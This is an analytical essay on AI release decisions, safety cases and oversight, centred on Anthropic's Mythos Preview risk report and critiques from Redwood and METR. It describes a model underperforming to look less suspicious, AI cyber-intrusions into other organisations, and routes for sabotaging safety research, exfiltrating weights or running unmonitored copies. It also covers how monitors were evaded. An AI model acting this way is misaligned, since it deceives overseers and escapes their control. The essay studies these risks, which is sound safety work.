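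**Published weights.** When a lab lets anyone download a model's weights, it can no longer switch off every copy or see how people use it. Mowshowitz therefore thinks labs can responsibly move much faster with closed iterative deployment, in which the lab keeps the weights, than with open. Keeping a model on the lab's own servers for a year before publishing it would help, but people who download it can then remove its safeguards by further training. OpenAI accepts that a lab should consider such changes before it shares weights. The lab can make the most obvious changes itself, and testing the result is a better guide to what criminals could do than a year of records from the protected version.

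Except in the case of flattery, these judgements depend on knowing something about the failure before it happens. A lab that can't say how a fault would first appear has no reason to assume it would start small. Iterative deployment therefore needs pre-release evidence and can't replace it. Even when all four conditions hold, releasing a model is a poor way to learn something that a simple test would have shown.

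### Who pays for the lesson?

GPT-4o users in April 2025 did not know they were helping OpenAI find a fault. The company had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. It now promises to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. Its planned trials go further because volunteers would choose to take part. However, they could consent only to the risks OpenAI could describe, and volunteers who enjoy testing software may be less vulnerable to flattery than the people it would hurt most.

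Many of the people at risk from a release are not users. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons, but it reached 15. The unexpected fallout caused deaths, whose number is still disputed, and seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The designers learned that their forecast was wrong, but other people suffered the harm. The victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic that began with a released model would be in the same position, and the lab could not have obtained their consent through terms of service.

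The gravest risks of releasing a system fall on everyone. Marks, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, says AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. He says they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible developers. The second reason has some merit, since a careful lab that stops may only give the lead to a careless one. But each lab can say the same about its rivals, and the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to any lab's plans.

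Delaying a release also means that people who would have used a better model for medical advice or to defend their computers have to wait, and OpenAI is right that gradual releases give society time to adjust. These benefits can justify exposing people to faults like flattery, provided that the lab tells them and acts quickly. They are a much weaker justification when the harm would fall on people who had no choice and whom nobody could compensate. In those cases the lab should have to show that the risk is acceptable before release, which reverses the burden of proof that worried Brundage.

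## How can the evidence be combined into one case, and who should check it?

If a lab has to show that a risk is acceptable before it releases a system, someone must combine test scores, replays, audits and incident reports into an argument for or against release. Other industries do this with a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator set goals and required operators to argue that they had met them, instead of writing detailed rules and checking that operators followed them. The reasoning was that the people who build and run a fast-changing technology know best how to make it safe, while rules tend to lag behind.

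Other British industries adopted safety cases later, usually after a disaster of their own. Offshore oil did so after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and sketches an example for an AI model.

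| Part | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, or main claim | What counts as safe enough | The chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more is below one in ten million a year |
| Argument | Why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective | The model lacks the abilities that such an event would require |
| Evidence | The facts that the argument relies on | Capability evaluations, expert advice on where the danger begins, red-team reports |
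| Scope | The conditions under which the case holds | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and the lab monitors use; the case lapses once better tools have improved the model by more than a year's expected progress |

A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the lab has to show otherwise. It can't do this just by saying that it ran the best available tests or followed its own safety framework. It also has to explain why a model that stays within the framework's limits is safe enough.

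Joshua Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 paper shaped much of the later work on AI safety cases, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the system could not cause the harm even if it tried.
- Control: the system might be able to cause the harm, but monitoring, restricted access and other safeguards would prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm despite the safeguards, but it would not.
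- Deference: an AI adviser that people have good reason to trust judges the system to be safe.

Labs tend to move down this list as their models improve, because each argument stops working at some level of ability. Trustworthiness is much harder to support than inability because it requires evidence about what a model would do in untested situations. Labs already take a small step towards deference when they let one model grade another's behaviour.

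### How doubts add up

Suppose that a case depends on five claims, all of which must be true, and that the lab is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.95^5

which is about 23%. Each claim looked solid, but the case as a whole has almost a one in four chance of containing an error. To reduce that to 1%, the lab would have to be about 99.8% sure of every claim.

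An error in the argument can also matter more than the risk that the argument calculates. Say that a case puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten million a year, and that a reviewer is 99% sure the case is sound. If it is unsound, she thinks the chance might be one in 1,000. Her overall estimate is then

0.99 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000

or about one in 100,000, which is 100 times the limit in the example above. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the case is wrong. Further tests that confirmed the figure of one in ten million would hardly help her, but a good reason to trust the argument would.

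Several pieces of evidence for the same claim should reduce doubt, because they would all have to be misleading at once for the claim to be false. How much they reduce it depends on whether they would fail for the same reason. For example, a lab might think there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous hidden aim, and run two checks: an automated audit and a set of test scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Each check misses a fifth of such aims and never raises a false alarm.

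| Checks that found nothing | Chance of a hidden aim |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 2.2% |
| Two that miss aims for unrelated reasons | 0.4% |
| Two that share three quarters of their misses | 1.6% |

The two checks might miss the same problems because a model that recognises one kind of test also recognises the other. In that case the second check adds very little, although the lab appears to have twice as much evidence.

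### Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which the company published when it announced Mythos Preview in April, is a detailed real example. Anthropic calls it a risk report, but it has most of the parts of a safety case. It asks whether the model might misuse its position inside a powerful organisation in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and it considers six ways this could happen:

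1. The model does consistently poor work on safety research.
2. It sabotages a few well-chosen experiments.
3. It hides weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit.
4. It corrupts the training data of its successors.
5. It copies its weights to an outside computer and runs there.
6. It runs an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's own computers.

Any of these can do harm only if the model attempts it and succeeds. The report therefore has two pillars, one about whether the model would try and one about whether monitoring and security would stop it. The table lists the main claims, along with weaknesses that Anthropic itself reports.

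| Claim | Some of the evidence | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training was unlikely to give the model a harmful aim | Earlier models showed no sign of one, and a review of the training tasks found none that clearly rewarded seeking power | The jump in ability from the previous model was unusually large |
| Monitors would have noticed bad habits forming in training | They rated about 90% of known ways of cheating as severe problems | When Mythos Preview could rewrite its cheating up to 50 times, about 40% of the methods avoided that rating |
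| The model showed no harmful aim | An alignment audit and weeks of real internal use | An audit missed a model that Anthropic had misaligned on purpose |
| It could not have hidden one | It completed secret side tasks unnoticed only about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length | Earlier models had managed almost none |
| Monitors would catch a harmful act | They flagged 97% of attempts at such side tasks | The best attack that a METR tester devised escaped them almost every time |

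Anthropic grades the factors that reduce each of the six risks, and rates no factor higher than "moderate". It concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The report is unusually frank about Anthropic's mistakes. For example, in about 8% of one stage of training, a technical error let the scoring program see the model's private reasoning, which could have taught the model to make that reasoning look harmless. Anthropic doesn't think its errors created significant risk this time, but says the same standard of care wouldn't be enough for more capable models.

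In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) examined the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and judged the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". It relied on four claims, one of which was that the model had limited ability to carry out long software tasks or to reason without writing anything down. By April, the company had mostly stopped relying on limits to the model's general ability. It thought Mythos Preview might be able to do everything the six routes required, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. The case therefore depended more on the remaining claims, but the rating changed by only a few words. Neither rating includes a number, so a reader can't tell how much the risk had grown.

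### Would the assessment have caught a deceptive model?

Anthropic found no harmful aim and considers three possible explanations. The model may have none, it may have hidden one, or it may have one that appears only in situations that did not arise. Anthropic thinks a hidden aim is unlikely because the model is bad at keeping secrets. It thinks an aim that appears only in other situations is also unlikely, because weeks of real work probably included opportunities for every kind of harm on Anthropic's list.

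Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to guard against misaligned AI, disputes the claim that the assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Such a model has a consistent harmful aim that influences most of what it does, unlike one that misbehaves only after an odd prompt. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist raised a similar objection to an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4: if the model were deceptive, "wouldn't you have observed the same things you're reporting here?" nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was deceptive, but said that little of that doubt came from Anthropic's evidence.

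Much of the case depends on how well Anthropic has shown that Mythos Preview can't keep secrets. In one test, Anthropic gave the model a password and told it never to reveal the password, while another model tried to extract it over a long conversation. Mythos Preview and all the other recent models often gave the password away. But a deceptive model would have a reason to do badly on such tests, since a poor score makes its developers trust their monitoring.

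Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because scores on the secret side tasks rose by a plausible amount from one model to the next, and a model would struggle to fake that pattern without writing down some of its reasoning. The argument is reasonable, but two results in the same report weaken it. Anthropic was surprised that Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor on the password test and on a test of whether it could act at a chosen low rate. Also, in a test of research skill, the model once had several unfairly good answers to choose from and submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

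Anthropic's auditors failed to discover that the company had trained a model to put faults into code, but only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. Audits had succeeded in earlier exercises, although a fully automated version once found only seven of ten planted quirks. Anthropic points out that the behaviour would not have appeared in the way staff were using its models, and that its monitors detect it when it does appear. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company has to rely on monitoring if staff start using the model with new tools.

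The two pillars therefore both depend partly on the assumption that the model can't reliably hide its intentions. If it could, the auditors might have missed a harmful aim, and the monitors that read its reasoning might also miss the harmful act. If Anthropic were 90% sure of each pillar, the chance of both failing would be 1% if they were independent and 10% if all the doubt came from the shared assumption. The real figure is probably in between, because some defences don't depend on what the model reveals. For example, limits on how fast data can leave the company's network would slow the theft of weights even if the model hid its intentions.

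Anthropic has another argument for its monitors, which is that a model willing to attack would probably do so more than once. If it attacks with probability p at each of n opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack is

n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

For a large n, the chance that the model attacks exactly once is never more than about 37%, even if it picks the best possible p. Otherwise it either doesn't attack or attacks at least twice, which gives the monitors another chance to catch it. But a second chance helps much less if the monitors miss the second attack for the same reason as the first, and it doesn't help at all if the first attack can't be undone.

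Redwood Research accepts that current assessments are not critical, because models at the level of Mythos Preview seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. On that view, Anthropic probably reached the right conclusion but overstated how much its assessment supported that conclusion. General reasons to expect a model to be harmless get weaker as models become more capable, so a lab that overrates its assessment will stay confident for too long.

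In April, Anthropic predicted that a much more capable model with similar tendencies would pose a higher risk, and its August 2026 report raised the rating to "low".

### Cases written to confirm

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

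Nancy Leveson, one of the investigators of the Therac-25 accidents, thinks the method encourages this mistake. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that there is no conclusive evidence that they work, and that industries mostly adopt them because they seem sensible. Buhl and colleagues add that most practitioners consider them effective, which is some evidence, though the people who worked on the Nimrod might well have said the same in 2005.

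AI safety cases may also be weak because AI researchers have borrowed the name from older industries without much of the practice, an objection made in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In those industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. AI researchers have mostly written about safety cases made at release, in which a lab argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers would not accept that argument for a jet engine. They consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one step in showing that those decisions worked.

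The comparison is fair, although labs can't yet fully meet the standard it implies. An engineer knows why a thicker blade is stronger, but a lab often has to run a test to find out what a change in training did. Anthropic's April report partly answers the criticism, since it covers the choice of training tasks and the monitoring of training as well as tests of the finished model. A lab could go further by using the safety case to choose between designs. For instance, it might reject a more efficient type of model because nobody could read its reasoning.

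Feakins and colleagues also discuss a more basic criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, who tested whether researchers could recover hidden abilities from password-locked models. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. But someone still has to use that evidence to make a decision. The table of claims about Mythos Preview is useful because it lets a critic like Redwood identify the step in doubt. The danger Greenblatt describes is greatest when a safety case's authors have already decided on the answer.

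### OpenAI's dissenting report

In September 2026 OpenAI addressed part of this problem by publishing guidelines on how a lab should make and check a safety argument before any further reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the process works as follows:

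1. The training team writes the case, which covers how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team has to answer the dissenting report.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run.
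5. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all the affected training takes effect.

Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. OpenAI says it is still putting the guidelines into practice.

The dissenting report is the best answer so far to Leveson's objection, because it gives someone the job of showing that the system is unsafe. The dissenter is more likely to find problems if they are experienced, have full access and a month rather than two days, and don't receive a bonus that depends on the next release. A lab could test the dissenter by planting a serious error in a case and seeing whether they find it.

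Individual vetoes also help, because one worried leader doesn't have to persuade the others. But everyone with a veto works for the company, and they may all have the same reasons to want the training to go ahead. The guidelines also cover only training, so a lab would need a similar process for release, which involves a much wider range of users.

Even an honest process can fail if the people who make the decision don't understand the case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that writing a good safety case used to prove that somebody understood the system, but no longer does when an AI can write a coherent case in minutes and the company is in a hurry. They propose that each decision-maker sign a statement of what she understands and what she doesn't, and that others test whether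 she can explain the case, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They have tried the method only on two worked scenarios and not yet given the tests to real decision-makers. Still, it would take little effort to ask a chief executive before a release which single finding would change her mind.

### Who checks, and what can they see?

People outside the lab have less reason to want a particular answer. They differ greatly in what they can learn, and none of the outside checkers below can forbid a release.

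| Who checks | What they can examine | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors embedded at OpenAI | The alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring, from inside the company | They have no legal power to |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's August report | The company's internal version of the report | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that labs provide, sometimes with safeguards off | No |
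| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models that labs provide under voluntary agreements | No |
| State of California | Documents that developers must publish or send to the state | No, but it can seek fines afterwards |

METR's work for Anthropic shows how much access matters. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and say they based it on the report alone. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions, but an unwelcome review might never have been published. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

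A reviewer who sees only a report can find gaps in its reasoning but can't easily find what its authors left out. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff gathering material to share with METR found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing to share the raw records with outsiders had improved Anthropic's own account before METR examined anything.

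Deeper access has also produced more direct results. Before the April report, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company then fixed. Anthropic learned from this work that one human strategy could evade the monitors almost completely, which careful reading alone would not have shown.

OpenAI's embedded assessors may be able to do similar work across more of the company, but the arrangement is too new to have much of a record. Assessors who work closely with a lab can see more, but they can also become reluctant to offend it, particularly if the lab decides whether to invite them back. Fixed terms and a guaranteed right to publish would reduce that pressure.

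### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't depend on labs for its income, can recruit specialists, and can use secret information about threats. But labs give it models by agreement, and because it isn't a regulator, it can't order them to delay a release.

Tests by an independent organisation can share the weaknesses of the lab's own tests. The AI Security Institute found that neither Mythos Preview nor a later model, Opus 4.7, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. It also found that every model it tested could reliably tell these tests from real use when asked. The institute says its results are therefore not enough to conclude that the models would never undermine safety work. Anthropic's own tests have the same weakness, so the two sets of results together may be little stronger as evidence than either set alone. Outside testers add the most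 evidence when they try something that the lab has not.

Testers need checking as well. Anthropic notes that in the July incident the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its standard practice in such tests at the time. According to AISI (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm, though the institute still regards it as serious. The institute published its own incident report. Later, it and Anthropic investigated the model's behaviour separately and published their findings on the same day in October, so outsiders can compare the two accounts instead of having to trust either one alone.

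The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the government's standards agency. It took over agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, which let it test their major new models before and after release. These tests can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no private assessor has. But the tests are voluntary, so a lab can decline them if it expects an unfavorable result, or release the model despite one.

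### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. The state can seek a penalty of up to a million dollars for each violation. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law with GPT-5.3-Codex.

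The law makes it harder for a lab to ignore its own promises. But it lets each developer write those promises, and it doesn't require the state to test or approve a model. A lab with a weak framework could follow it, publish an unconvincing assessment and release the model on the same day. A million dollars is also very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Anthropic says its risk reports may meet some legal requirements, but that it did not design them to meet every one and covers the rest in separate documents. A reader who wants to know why the company thinks a model is safe will therefore learn more from these voluntary reports than from the minimum the law requires. Other developers don't have to write such reports.

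Nuclear and aviation regulators can read a safety case and refuse permission. Giving an AI regulator the same power would be of limited use today, because it would have to judge cases that experts can't agree on, with far fewer specialists than the labs have. It might approve whatever it couldn't refute, or block useful models out of caution. A narrower power would be easier to justify. A regulator could require a lab to give qualified outsiders its raw transcripts and a version of the model without safeguards, let them publish without the lab's consent, and delay the release for a few weeks if they found a serious flaw in the case, even if they couldn't prove that a disaster was coming. The lab would then have to fix the argument or the model.
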